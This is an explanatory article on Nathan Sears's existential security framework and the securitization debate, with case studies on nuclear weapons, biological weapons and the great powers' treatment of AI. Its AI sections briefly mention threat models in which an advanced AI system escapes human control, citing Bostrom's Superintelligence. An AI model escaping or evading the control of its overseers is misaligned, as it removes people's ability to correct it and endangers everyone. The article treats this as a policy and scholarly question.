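# Nathan Sears's existential security framework and the debate over securitizing AI risk

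## Securitization theory before Sears, 1995 to 2012

Existential security is a framework for security policy that aims at the survival of humankind rather than the security of states or individuals. The political scientist Nathan Sears proposed it in the journal *Global Policy* in 2020, in response to human-made dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. He later used the same ideas to explain why great powers so often fail to act on such dangers. Since 2023, writers on artificial intelligence have used his work to debate whether governments should treat advanced AI as a matter of survival, and if so, whose survival.

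Sears took much of his vocabulary from securitization theory, which the "Copenhagen School", a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed in the 1990s. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Researchers who use the theory study who declares an issue a threat, on whose behalf, and who accepts the claim. They mostly set aside whether the threat is real.

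### Two older views of security

Security studies traditionally treated security as an objective condition of states. A state was secure if it could defend itself against attack, and the analyst's job was to measure the danger. By the end of the Cold War, some scholars found this view far too narrow. In their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson describe a field divided between scholars who wanted to keep the focus on the use of military force and others who wanted to add poverty, migration, state failure and the environment. The second edition of Buzan's *People, States and Fear*, published in 1991, gave those who wanted to broaden the field a framework of five sectors in which insecurity can arise: military, political, societal, economic and environmental.

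Wæver, a colleague of Buzan's in Copenhagen, thought the wideners had conceded too much. He argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that they accepted that security is a reality prior to language and that more of it is always better, and only wanted to count more issues as security problems. That expansion has no natural limit, since the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg had based a concept of security on four human needs (survival, development, freedom and identity), and almost anything can harm an individual in one of those respects. Because of its history, the word "security" also still evokes threat and defense and gives the state a leading role, which is "not always an improvement" when the problem is, for instance, a polluted river.

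Wæver held in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state, and that no literature or tradition of security exists in non-state terms. Much of the work that followed him was less restrictive on this point. He was willing to widen the range of threats to include economic or political developments, if they might overturn the political order within a state and so "alter the premises for all other questions". Sears's choice of humankind as the thing to protect conflicts with Wæver's restriction to the state, though Wæver later loosened it.

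### The securitizing move

Wæver used the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on speech acts to explain how something comes to be labelled a threat. Speech acts are utterances that perform an action instead of describing something, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. When a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, the speaker moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver therefore held that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so".

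Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the fullest version of the theory in *Security* (1998), which presented security as a particular type of politics that can arise over a wide range of issues. As McDonald shows in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), the 1995 version held that the speech act produced security more or less by itself, but the 1998 version treated it as a "securitizing move", an attempt that succeeds only if an audience consents.

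A move begins when the securitizing actor, who may be a minister, a party or a pressure group, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something, called the referent object. The referent object must have "a legitimate claim to survival", in the words of the 1998 book (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept*, 2025). It is usually a state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or a single species. The actor then asks for extraordinary measures, such as the use of force or the suspension of civil rights. Finally, an audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, accepts or rejects both the description of the threat and the remedy. The speaker's authority, the form of the claim and any resemblance to dangers the audience remembers all affect the odds of acceptance.

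A thought experiment from the later debate over AI illustrates the process. Country A builds a coal power station near its border, and the smoke kills ten citizens of country B every year. Hardly anyone would expect B to bomb the plant. If A then fires a missile that kills five people in B, an air strike on the launch site becomes a real possibility, even though the smoke kills twice as many people every year.

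Suppose B's president goes on television after the missile lands. The president (the actor) says that A's missiles (the threat) endanger B's existence as a sovereign state (the referent object) and asks for an immediate strike without the usual weeks of debate (the extraordinary measure). Parliament and the public (the audience) will probably agree, because the attack looks like the start of a war. The same speech about the power station's smoke would probably fail, and B would seek damages instead. But the president could still securitize the smoke by convincing parliament that A was poisoning the border provinces to drive people out.

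Some dangers are easier to securitize than others. Wæver described security problems as developments that threaten a state's independence in a particularly rapid or dramatic way, and a missile fits that description better than a chimney does. But the most rapid or dramatic threats are not always the most harmful. Critical Legal Thinking notes that road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war since September 2001.

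The theory's weakest element is the audience. McDonald argues that the audience and the "facilitating conditions" of success are so underdeveloped that both effectively sit outside the framework, leaving it unclear why some claims resonate and how an observer would know that they had. He also objects to the focus on leaders' speeches at a single moment. Television pictures of the World Trade Center also shaped American ideas of threat, and the "Paris School" around Didier Bigo finds security in the daily routines of border guards and surveillance officials, which require no dramatic speech. The problem with audiences makes it especially hard to explain why a warning failed. Without some independent sign of acceptance, saying that the audience did not accept the warning comes close to restating the failure.

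### Why Wæver preferred normal politics

The 1998 book sorts issues by how people handle them. Some never enter politics, while others become matters of public policy, where governments make decisions and allocate money under the ordinary rules and opponents can argue back. Securitization moves an issue beyond those rules into emergency mode, and desecuritization returns it to ordinary bargaining. The Copenhagen School generally preferred desecuritization.

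One reason was that a successful securitizing move gives power to the people who name the threat, because they also decide what must be done about it. Wæver quoted Thomas Hobbes, who made the sovereign the judge of both the means of peace and whatever hinders it, and concluded that rulers can easily use this position for their own ends. People who invoke security to press for radical change therefore face rulers who can change the rules partway through.

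Wæver took another reason from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Entering a war is a political decision, but once a state is fighting, it has to follow the grammar of war. Victory replaces the political purpose as the immediate aim, each side has reason to commit all its forces, and the war ends in victory or defeat. Wæver thought this sequence of challenge, resistance and escalation could recur in non-military fields. That is a poor way to handle a problem that needs compromise or decades of patient management. It also tempts people to look for an enemy, and Baele and Thomson note that critics see securitization as a way of blaming particular categories of people.

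The preference for desecuritization came partly from the period in which the theory began. Wæver's first paper, in 1989, gave more attention to desecuritization than to securitization because he was thinking about how Europe might leave the security logic of the Cold War behind. By 1998, according to McDonald, Wæver and his co-authors still regarded securitization as a failure of normal politics but now put most of their effort into analyzing it.

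Climate change is the hard case for this preference. Some critics argue that the danger is so grave that governments ought to securitize it, since nothing less will mobilize the necessary resources. Oels (2012) explains the Copenhagen School's answer that decisive climate action is desirable but does not justify emergency rule by undemocratic procedures. Oels also points out that there was no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures in climate policy, so by the school's own standard the securitization had failed. That finding should trouble both sides, because it means that neither the abuse of power that opponents of securitization feared nor the emergency effort that its advocates hoped for had occurred.

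### Securitization above the state

Climate change also raises a question of scale, since the thing in danger is larger than any state. The Copenhagen School had long concentrated on what it called the middle level of world politics, where states and other collective units form friendships and enmities. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) asked whether their earlier work had underestimated how much happens between the middle level and the world as a whole. They used the term macrosecuritization for securitization on a scale above the state, with a referent object such as a civilization or humanity. A "security constellation" is the wider pattern formed by securitizations on different scales.

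The Cold War shows how national securitizations can fit within a larger one. A West German government worried about Soviet tanks and an American one about Soviet missiles, and each could present its worry as part of the defense of the free world. This gave them a common enemy and put their armies and budgets behind the larger cause. In a note on theories of hegemony, Buzan and Wæver side with writers who hold that a dominant project must accommodate and assist other projects in order to absorb them. Applied to security, this implies that a macrosecuritization will last longest where it serves purposes its members already have.

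Ideology affects how well such a bloc holds together. Buzan and Wæver observe that liberal democracies readily recognize one another as similar, whereas fascist states see one another as different because their core belief is ethnic nationalism. Each communist state, they add, tends to regard itself as communism's only true representative.

They gave two explanations for the dominance of the middle level, and both count against humanity as a referent object. Collective units easily cast each other as threats. In the war on terror, for example, each side used the other's words as evidence. George W. Bush used the word "crusade" once in the days after the September 2001 attacks and quickly retreated from it, but Osama bin Laden went on to cite the remark at least five times. States and civilizations can sustain themselves on this kind of rivalry for generations because there is always an outsider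 to define them against. Humanity as a whole has no such outsider, and global warming has no enemy leader whose words can be used as evidence of a threat.

The other explanation is that it is hard to find an audience for claims made on behalf of the whole system. Humanity has no parliament that could accept such a claim and vote emergency powers, so anyone who appeals on its behalf has to persuade national governments, which answer to national publics. Such appeals are still possible, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has made one since 1947 with its Doomsday Clock, which Buzan and Wæver cite. But the difficulty of finding an audience suggests that a story about humanity will usually be at a disadvantage against a story about a rival nation. Sears later built his account of great-power failure around the contest between the two.

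### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Some scholars had meanwhile begun to argue that risk was the new security. They said governments were making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at hypothetical dangers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, accepted that something had changed but denied that it was a new form of securitization. He identified a separate speech act, riskification, which presents an issue as a risk for governments to manage through long-term precaution rather than as a direct threat to defeat.

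A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army at the border, while a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, such as a town built on a flood plain. Securitization leads to a plan for defending the referent object against an adversary, whereas riskification leads to a plan "to govern the conditions of possibility for harm", as Corry puts it in a passage that Morsut and Engen quote in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (2023). The table compares these two logics with the Copenhagen School's account of normal politics.

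| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | A definite danger that could destroy the referent object | Conditions that make harm possible, often from several sources | A public problem on which interests and values differ |
| Time frame | Immediate | Long and uncertain | The usual run of laws, budgets and elections |
| Demands | Urgent defense | Precaution, preparedness and resilience | Debate, bargaining and a decision |
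| Permits | Measures outside the ordinary rules | Permanent programs to reduce vulnerability | What the existing rules allow, weighed against other goals |

In the missile example, B would carry out an air strike on the launch site under threat logic. Under risk logic, B would build shelters, install early warning and perhaps open a hotline to A's capital, and keep them running for decades. Under normal politics, B's parties would argue over whether to spend the money on hospitals instead.

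Corry tested the idea by rereading studies that claimed climate change had been securitized. Oels noted that emergency measures were missing, and Corry's distinction between securitization and riskification offers a different way to interpret their absence. Plans to adapt to a warmer climate and make societies less vulnerable look like a failed securitization if emergency powers are the test, but they are what a successful riskification would produce.

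Corry acknowledged that risk logic has its own dangers. Emergency powers lose their justification when an enemy surrenders, but a vulnerability may never disappear, so the programs that manage it have no obvious end. They can extend to what Morsut and Engen describe as long-term "societal engineering", guiding the public toward particular ways of thinking and acting. Morsut and Engen also point out that Corry did not identify who does the riskifying, so it is unclear whom to hold responsible.

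Morsut and Engen's main example, the lockdowns and mask rules of the COVID-19 pandemic, shows how hard it can be to separate precaution from securitization. They class these rules as precautionary measures that the public accepted as legitimate because the authorities explained them openly. But a lockdown is also an urgent response to a present danger, and it suspends liberties that normal politics protects. A Copenhagen scholar could call the same lockdown a clear case of securitization, even though the public consented to it.

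## The 2020 article and the objections to it

Buzan and Wæver had explained why appeals on behalf of humanity usually lose to appeals on behalf of a nation, but Sears still made humanity the object of security policy. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) argued that the nature of the dangers required a new framework. The article appeared in the first edition of *Global Policy: Next Generation*, the journal's initiative for early-career scholars. It was still the initiative's most cited publication when *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023) introduced a memorial forum on his work. Sears had died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35, according to the online obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He therefore never answered the objections raised in the forum by Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, who had earlier coined the term riskification.

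### From human-made dangers to a new frame

Sears's argument starts with anthropogenic existential threats, which are human-made dangers that could cause civilizational collapse or human extinction. An asteroid does not qualify, however large, because nobody made it. A war that kills millions but leaves most of the world's governments, trade and farming intact does not qualify either. In his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), fellow researcher Haydn Belfield gives nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence as examples. The definition covers the source and size of a danger but sets no minimum probability, so it includes both nuclear war, for which the weapons already exist, and losing control of an AI system that nobody has built yet.

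Sears then argues that these dangers are security issues because he defines security as protection from threats to the survival of a referent object. By that definition, nuclear winter is a security threat to humankind just as invasion is to a state. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, quote his claim that this logic is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content". The claim allows Sears to keep the Copenhagen School's vocabulary of existential threats and exceptional measures while replacing the state with humankind as the referent object.

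The lower end of Sears's definition, the collapse of civilization, does not match his referent object, humankind. Civilization could collapse and leave hundreds of millions of people alive, and humankind would then have survived. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), which applies the framework to nuclear weapons, resolves the mismatch by protecting "advanced civilisation" as well as the species. It also places no value on futures in which advanced civilization has collapsed, though people who survived the collapse might disagree.

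Sears next has to show that the existing frameworks are inadequate. Human security concerns the safety of individual people. In *Human Security*, Harries and Rodríguez trace the concept to a 1994 United Nations development report. Sears writes in his abstract that it has "serious limitations", and one of them follows from its focus on individuals. A government that ranks dangers by the harm they do to people now will put malaria ahead of a small yearly chance of a war that ends civilization. It will also tend to leave out people who have not been born.

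Nurse disagrees in *Human Security and Existential Threats*, and makes preventing existential threats a key priority for human security, partly for the sake of future generations. Human security can be extended this way because a danger to everyone is also a danger to each person. But a version that protects civilization and future generations differs from Sears's framework mainly in name.

Sears's more serious charge against national security is that applying it could make existential threats worse. In the abstract of a related paper, reproduced in the obituary, he identifies the methods of national security as war, military force and the balance of power. These methods work by weakening or frightening a rival. If two states respond to the danger of nuclear war by building more warheads, each may deter the other slightly better, but a war between them would kill more people.

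The record of deterrence partly supports this charge. Lewis-Jones cites a war game in which researchers played out a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan 15 times, and three of the games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. But each game began with the conflict under way, so the results can't be used to estimate how often deterrence prevents one. Campbell Craig, whom Lewis-Jones also cites, credits nuclear fear with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from going to war. Deterrence may well have made great-power wars rarer while making the worst possible war far deadlier. Sears wrote only that the national frame "could" exacerbate the threats, and the evidence supports a claim of about that strength.

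### The three frames compared

According to Hobson and Corry, Sears contrasted the existing frameworks by scale, referent object, priorities among threats and means. In the table below, the referent object, core value and main threats of existential security come from his abstract. The other three entries in that column come from an AI-generated summary of his article, so they are less certain. The columns for national and human security give the ordinary meanings of those terms.

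| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | Individual people | Humankind |
| Core value | Independence and territory | Safety, livelihood and dignity | The survival of humanity |
| Main threats | Hostile states and armed groups | Hunger, disease, violence and repression | Human-made dangers that could end civilization or the species |
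| Means of protection | Armed force, alliances and deterrence | Development, human rights and relief | Mutual restraint and resilience, backed by a broad range of capabilities |
| Actors | National governments and their armed forces | Governments, UN agencies and aid organizations | States and global political institutions |
| Time span | Present rivalries and foreseeable wars | Mostly the lives of people now | Many generations |

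Of the two means in the last column, only restraint has to be mutual, because a state that gives up a weapon alone may just make itself weaker. A government can build resilience whatever its rivals do, for example by storing food, hardening its power grid or building hospitals.

Lewis-Jones concludes that existential security from nuclear weapons probably requires abolishing them. A state that accepts this conclusion still has to survive until the last warhead is gone, and disarmament that failed halfway could be highly destabilizing. Resilience offers less protection against nuclear weapons than against other threats, although food reserves might save many people in countries that were not bombed.

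Climate change fits the framework differently because no hostile power is behind it. *A New Vision of National Security* points out that countries with a long history of burning fossil fuels have largely created the threat themselves, and that none of them can remove it alone. Restraint here means cutting emissions together, and resilience means preparing for the warming that still occurs. The national security frame suits neither task well, though it seems more likely to waste effort here than to cause a catastrophe.

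Protecting against engineered pathogens requires restraint in weapons programs and dangerous research, along with vaccines and disease surveillance. Sears's remarks on COVID-19 suggest that he would have relied heavily on resilience. He told Belfield that "we don't need millions dead to put serious pressure on social systems", and wanted more research on how societies hold up during a catastrophe. If an outbreak far short of extinction can put that much strain on a society, the danger of collapse may begin at a lower death toll than a count of lethal doses would suggest.

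AI is the hardest of the four threats to fit into the framework. Mutual restraint would mean that states hold back systems they cannot reliably control, even when a rival might build one first. Inspectors can count missiles, but the danger from an AI system depends on abilities and behavior that its own developers may not fully understand. States would also give up more by holding back, because the same technology could bring new medicines and economic growth. The framework gives states a reason to cooperate, since a system that escapes control endangers the country that built it along with everyone else, but it does not include a way to verify an agreement.

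### Ord's standard for lasting safety

A policy that runs for many generations needs some standard for how much danger is acceptable. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed one, also called existential security, in *The Precipice*, a book published shortly before Sears's article. *What is existential security*, a forum post on the book, quotes Ord's definition of the term as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Ord uses the term for a condition that humanity might reach, while Sears uses it for a framework for making policy, which a government could adopt long before humanity reached Ord's condition.

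Staying low matters because even a small risk accumulates. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, and its chance of surviving 500 centuries would be below 1 percent. Suppose instead that the risk falls by a tenth each century, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on. The chance of surviving every century is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

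The separate risks add up to only 10 percent, however many centuries pass, so the product never falls below 90 percent. *What is existential security* adds that a small enough constant risk would also suffice. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year would amount to about 1 percent over a trillion years.

Ord and Sears also count different dangers. Ord is concerned with the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes an inescapable dystopia, even if civilization kept running. Sears's definition would exclude that dystopia. It would include a collapse from which humanity recovered after a few centuries, whereas Ord counts only a permanent collapse. Natural dangers such as asteroids add to the total risk that Ord wants to reduce, but fall outside Sears's definition.

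### Real threats and the theory of constructed ones

Both Ord and Sears treat the dangers as facts about the world, which is awkward for Sears because the theory he borrowed mostly sets aside whether dangers are real. Hobson and Corry trace the problem to the wider field of existential risk studies, which in their view treats risks as hard facts and security as an attainable good, and has engaged little with social theory.

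The two positions are compatible up to a point. The blast of a hydrogen bomb is a physical fact that no speech can change. But people can see the same bomb as a danger to humanity or as what guarantees a nation's survival, and which view prevails depends on argument, authority and acceptance. Sears can therefore hold that the danger is real while using the theory to study its political treatment.

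By proposing that governments handle these dangers as security problems, Sears also takes part in the process that securitization theory describes. Hobson and Corry accordingly call existential security "itself a securitising move". The description fits, since Sears names a threat and a referent object and asks policymakers to accept both. An advocate of securitization has to show that the danger is real and that treating it as a security problem will do more good than harm. The Copenhagen School preferred normal politics because it doubted the second point, and evidence about warheads or emissions cannot remove that doubt.

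The theorist Rita Floyd has tried to supply the missing ethical test with her theory of just securitization. Lewis-Jones explains in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* that, under this theory, only a real existential threat can provide a just reason for extraordinary measures. That rules out some very violent events, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lewis-Jones draws on psychological research that classes them as a symbolic threat, because they struck symbols of American power but never endangered the existence of the United States. A large nuclear war would pass the test much more easily. The test is harder to apply to AI, because people disagree partly about whether the systems would be able and inclined to cause a catastrophe at all. Floyd's condition also leaves open who decides whether a threat is real, and a government that wants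 emergency powers has an interest in finding that it is.

### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry credit Sears with breaking new ground, and several of their objections apply to the whole field of existential risk. Their first objections concern the referent object, humanity. In the past, people who spoke for humanity or civilization often excluded others from it, grouping them with nature as "savages". Even a definition that includes everyone can hide large inequalities when it treats the world's population as one vulnerable species. Climate change endangers both the residents of a low-lying island and the owners of a coal company, but the two groups did not contribute equally to the danger and will not suffer equally from it.

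Sears had conceded much of this by September 2020. After reading an article on race and visions of the apocalypse, he wrote to Belfield that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference in the aim of 'creating humanity'". He added that communities may rank threats differently and imagine different responses, and that treating existential risk as a global priority "demands a truly global discussion". He also worried that a focus on the far future could lead scholars to overlook indigenous societies that have had to survive threats of genocide.

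The admission weakens the claim that humanity already exists as a single political subject. It weakens the idea of a shared danger less, since people can face the same nuclear winter without sharing an identity or being equally to blame. Sears's later work assigned blame unevenly, naming the United States, Russia and China as the states with the material capacity to destroy humanity.

Hobson and Corry also object that Sears treats risks as threats. He uses the language of threats for dangers that are often distant and uncertain, and they fear that this will combine the urgency of an emergency with the broad scope of risk management. Corry had already warned that programs to manage risk have no obvious end, and when the aim is to protect all of humanity, almost any activity could fall within them.

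Their example is the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in *Global Policy* in 2019. Bostrom asks what would follow if a future invention made it easy for a small group, or even one person, to devastate civilization. Police who waited for a crime would be too late, so preventing this might require watching everyone and intervening before anyone acted. Hobson and Corry write that such reasoning leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing".

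Bostrom's conclusion depends on his premise that individuals will gain this power, which Sears's framework does not need for most of its cases. Only a few governments control large nuclear arsenals, and their mutual restraint would not require surveillance in every home. The objection is strongest for engineered pathogens, which a small laboratory might one day be able to make, and it could also apply to AI if dangerous systems became cheap to run. Lewis-Jones responds differently, allowing that a securitization of humanity might really be a form of riskification but arguing that it could still be morally required. This argument preserves the moral case for action but does not limit how far the action may go.

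Sears's claim that the logic of security stays the same in any setting is also open to doubt. Hobson and Corry point out that Wæver took this logic from a particular history, in which institutions of "national security" replaced ministries of war from around 1940, above all in the United States. The logic came with a division between "us" and "them" and a sovereign state able to take exceptional measures. Humanity as a whole has no outsiders and no sovereign, so applying the logic on a planetary scale might bring in national security practices under a new name or, at worst, assume a world state without openly arguing for one.

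Proposals for controlling nuclear weapons show that this worry has some basis. According to Lewis-Jones, Craig argues that only a world state with a monopoly on war-making weapons can remove the danger. The political scientist Daniel Deudney prefers strong arms control, because he thinks states are far more likely to accept verified reductions than to give a central body decisive military power. His proposal shows that protecting humanity need not imply a world government. Hobson and Corry themselves say that Wæver thought the grammar of security evolves, though with "great inertia", so their history gives a reason for caution but does not prove that the transfer is impossible.

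Hobson and Corry's last concern is who would wield the power. They draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Whoever defines humanity and chooses the means of saving it would hold a similar position, and they fear that existential security would become "the practices of a global security elite" within existing hierarchies. Lewis-Jones's work on deterrence, for example, suggests that the UN Security Council might take control of the world's thermonuclear weapons. The council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and a veto, so the states responsible for most of the danger would be acting as humanity's guardians.

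Weaker states can also speak in humanity's name. Lewis-Jones cites Mexico's role in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation* similarly notes that many people in the Global South shared the humanitarian ideas of an earlier period, although those ideas often ignored continuing violence and economic exploitation. The article calls securitization "regressive" when it revives "the Other" as an existential threat and defends "our" territory against it. By that standard, securitization built around a danger common to all would at least have a better starting point than securitization built around an enemy.

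*Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk studies, warns of "response risk", the chance that experts will recommend measures that do humanity more harm than good. To guard against rule by a few, it asks the field to state its assumptions openly and make its judgments more democratic. This proposal is close to the global discussion that Sears wanted. But securitization gains its force by cutting debate short, and a discussion that gave every community a real say would be slow. Sears's framework needs speed if a danger is close, but without that discussion "humanity" would mean only the governments that use the word.

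For now, those governments would have to carry out any such policy. Lewis-Jones argues that existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest, and Belfield holds that "existential security is national security", because no nation can outlive humanity. This argument may be the best way to persuade a cabinet, but it also brings back the national perspective that Sears wanted to replace. From that perspective, a leader can accept that everyone is in danger and still conclude that the safest course is to stay ahead of a rival.

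## Why great powers fail to protect humanity, 2021 to 2023

In much of his remaining work, Sears tried to explain why no great power had adopted the framework he recommended in 2020. A colleague recalls in *Two meetings* that Sears was already developing his ideas about this question in the first week of his PhD, and that he presented the finished theory in Montreal in March 2023.

### Weapons that outgrew the state

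In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, Sears started from "historical security materialism", the view that the destructive technology of a period determines which ways of protecting people can work. A city wall, for example, protects well against spears but poorly against cannon. Sears called the means of causing harm the "forces of destruction" and the practices people use against them the "modes of protection". He argued that the same material facts also determine which political units can keep their people safe and which beliefs about security make sense.

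By this reasoning, nuclear weapons made the nation-state roughly as hard to defend as cannon had made the walled city. War, military force and the balance of power could preserve a state when the worst likely outcome was defeat, but they cannot preserve it through a large nuclear war, which would ruin the winner too, or protect it from a warming climate. Sears concluded that national security can no longer come first because states now depend on one another for survival.

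Hobson and Corry reply with a question: is national security "really obsolete, or do we only wish it to be so"? Governments do not behave as if it were obsolete. When a ruler's walls failed, he lost the city and neighboring rulers could learn from the loss, but a state that relies on nuclear deterrence gets no such lesson until deterrence fails, when it may be too late to use it. The material argument can therefore be correct about what protects people without explaining how governments behave.

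In another 2021 paper, *Great Powers, Polarity, and Existential Threats to Humanity*, Sears proposed calling a state a great power only if its own capabilities could destroy humanity. He measured eight leading states against three dangers: nuclear war, climate change and AI. China, Russia and the United States met the standard. France, India and the United Kingdom did not, nor did Germany and Japan, despite their wealth. The three states that qualified carried a special responsibility.

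The threshold is open to dispute. Lewis-Jones cites research suggesting that even a contained regional nuclear war could kill as many people as the Second World War and significantly change the climate. Sears's definition of an existential threat starts at the collapse of civilization, so if such a war could cause that, India may belong on the list too. The three dangers also leave out engineered pathogens, which a much weaker state might be able to make. For nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions, though, the list includes states whose refusal could defeat almost any agreement.

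### The theory of macrosecuritization failure

Sears examined those refusals in his 2022 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. By his definition, macrosecuritization fails when someone with "a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy" on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states then do too little to reduce or remove the danger. The definition excludes dangers that nobody credible has warned about, however serious.

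The definition partly fixes the greatest weakness of securitization theory, its vague account of the audience. For Sears, the audience that matters is the governments of the great powers, and he judges their acceptance by what they do. But someone then has to judge whether a response was sufficient, which requires a view about how large the danger really is. The Copenhagen School had tried to avoid taking such a view.

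Sears attributed the outcome to a contest between two security narratives. In "humanity securitization", humankind must be protected from the weapon or process itself, and the remedy is shared restraint. In "national securitization", the nation must be protected, usually from a rival, and the remedy is to gain or keep an advantage. The great powers may reach a consensus if the first narrative prevails among them, but if the second prevails, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and they put national power first.

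There is a risk of circularity here. If an observer concludes that the national narrative won because states chose national power, the narrative explains nothing. Sears needed conditions that someone could observe before the outcome, and he proposed three:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** When power is shifting, a rising state fears that an agreement will lock in its inferiority, and a leading state fears giving up its lead. When the balance is steady, restraint costs both of them less.
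- **The power and interests of domestic securitizing actors.** Scientists may warn of a danger to everyone while generals, ministries or companies warn of a rival. The side with better access to the government has the advantage.
- **The beliefs of political leaders.** A president who thinks of a new weapon mainly as a catastrophe in waiting will listen to different advisers from one who thinks of it as a winning weapon.

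### Atomic energy, 1942 to 1946

The dissertation's first detailed case begins during the Manhattan Project, when some of the project's scientists warned that an American monopoly on the atomic bomb would not last and that an arms race would follow. The physicist Niels Bohr took this warning to Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in 1944, but they rejected his proposal to approach the Soviet Union. After Hiroshima, the idea of international control gained official support. The United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy in January 1946. In June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the commission with a plan for an international authority and told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

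The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States would give up its bombs only after a system of inspection and punishment was in place, with no state able to veto the punishments. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Each side's proposal would have left the other exposed in the meantime, and by the end of 1946 the talks were effectively deadlocked.

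All three of Sears's conditions worked against agreement. The United States held a monopoly that both governments expected to be temporary, so the balance of power was about to shift. The scientists had lost much of their influence once the bomb was built, while the people who wanted to keep the bomb held office. As for the leaders, Harry Truman was "only half persuaded" of the case for international control and Stalin "seems never even to have considered it", according to the forum post *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. The post summarizes *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that takes up Sears's argument about the bomb.

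Stalin's attitude is a problem for the emphasis on narratives. If he never considered international control, a better appeal from American scientists would have changed little, because consensus requires every great power to agree and the scientists could reach only one government. Deudney (2024) describes the great powers' response to the bomb as "a giant spurt of rapid mobilisation", despite the danger to the species. A realist would expect rivals who could not trust each other to respond this way, regardless of what anyone said about humanity.

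### Biological weapons, 1968 to 1972

A quarter-century later, two of the same rivals did agree to give up a class of weapons. Britain proposed in 1968 to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones. In November 1969 Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program, saying that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty in 1971. In April 1972 states began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons.

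The conditions were far more favorable than in 1946. The two superpowers had reached rough nuclear parity, and neither expected biological weapons to upset it. Scientists such as the biologist Matthew Meselson had access to the White House, and few people in the armed forces fought hard for the biological weapons program. Nixon could therefore use the language of humanity with little to lose. But he also reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. If so, the humanity narrative prevailed partly because the United States could still rely on nuclear weapons, a national means of protection that is itself an existential threat.

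In his tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success. The Soviet Union later broke it by building the largest biological weapons program ever, which Belfield calls the only one whose capacity approached that of nuclear weapons. The convention had no inspection system that could have caught the violation.

This objection seriously weakens Sears's case as he framed it. His study period ends with the signing in 1972, when the consensus looked complete. But his definition depends on whether the response was sufficient to reduce the danger, and over the next two decades one of the two leading signatories made the danger worse. The convention did help establish that these weapons are illegitimate, and the American program did end. It would be fairer to say that the great powers agreed on a rule in 1972 but only one of them kept it.

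### Artificial intelligence from 2014

The third case was still in progress when Sears wrote. It starts in 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine far more capable than people could escape their control. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", a few weeks after the entrepreneur Elon Musk issued a similar warning. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published two open letters signed by many AI researchers. One called for research to keep AI safe and beneficial, and the other for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

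These people had expertise and fame but no power to commit a government. Governments mostly treated AI as a source of national strength. In 2017, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The US Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned that "America's technological predominance" was under threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) places this warning alongside the Chinese plan. International talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 but had produced no treaty by 2022.

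Sears counted AI as a failure because the great powers had reached no consensus that it endangered humanity, let alone taken extraordinary action. Instead, they had securitized it as a technology of national supremacy. His conditions for failure fit the case well: China was gaining on the United States, defense ministries had more influence than worried researchers, and leaders talked about winning.

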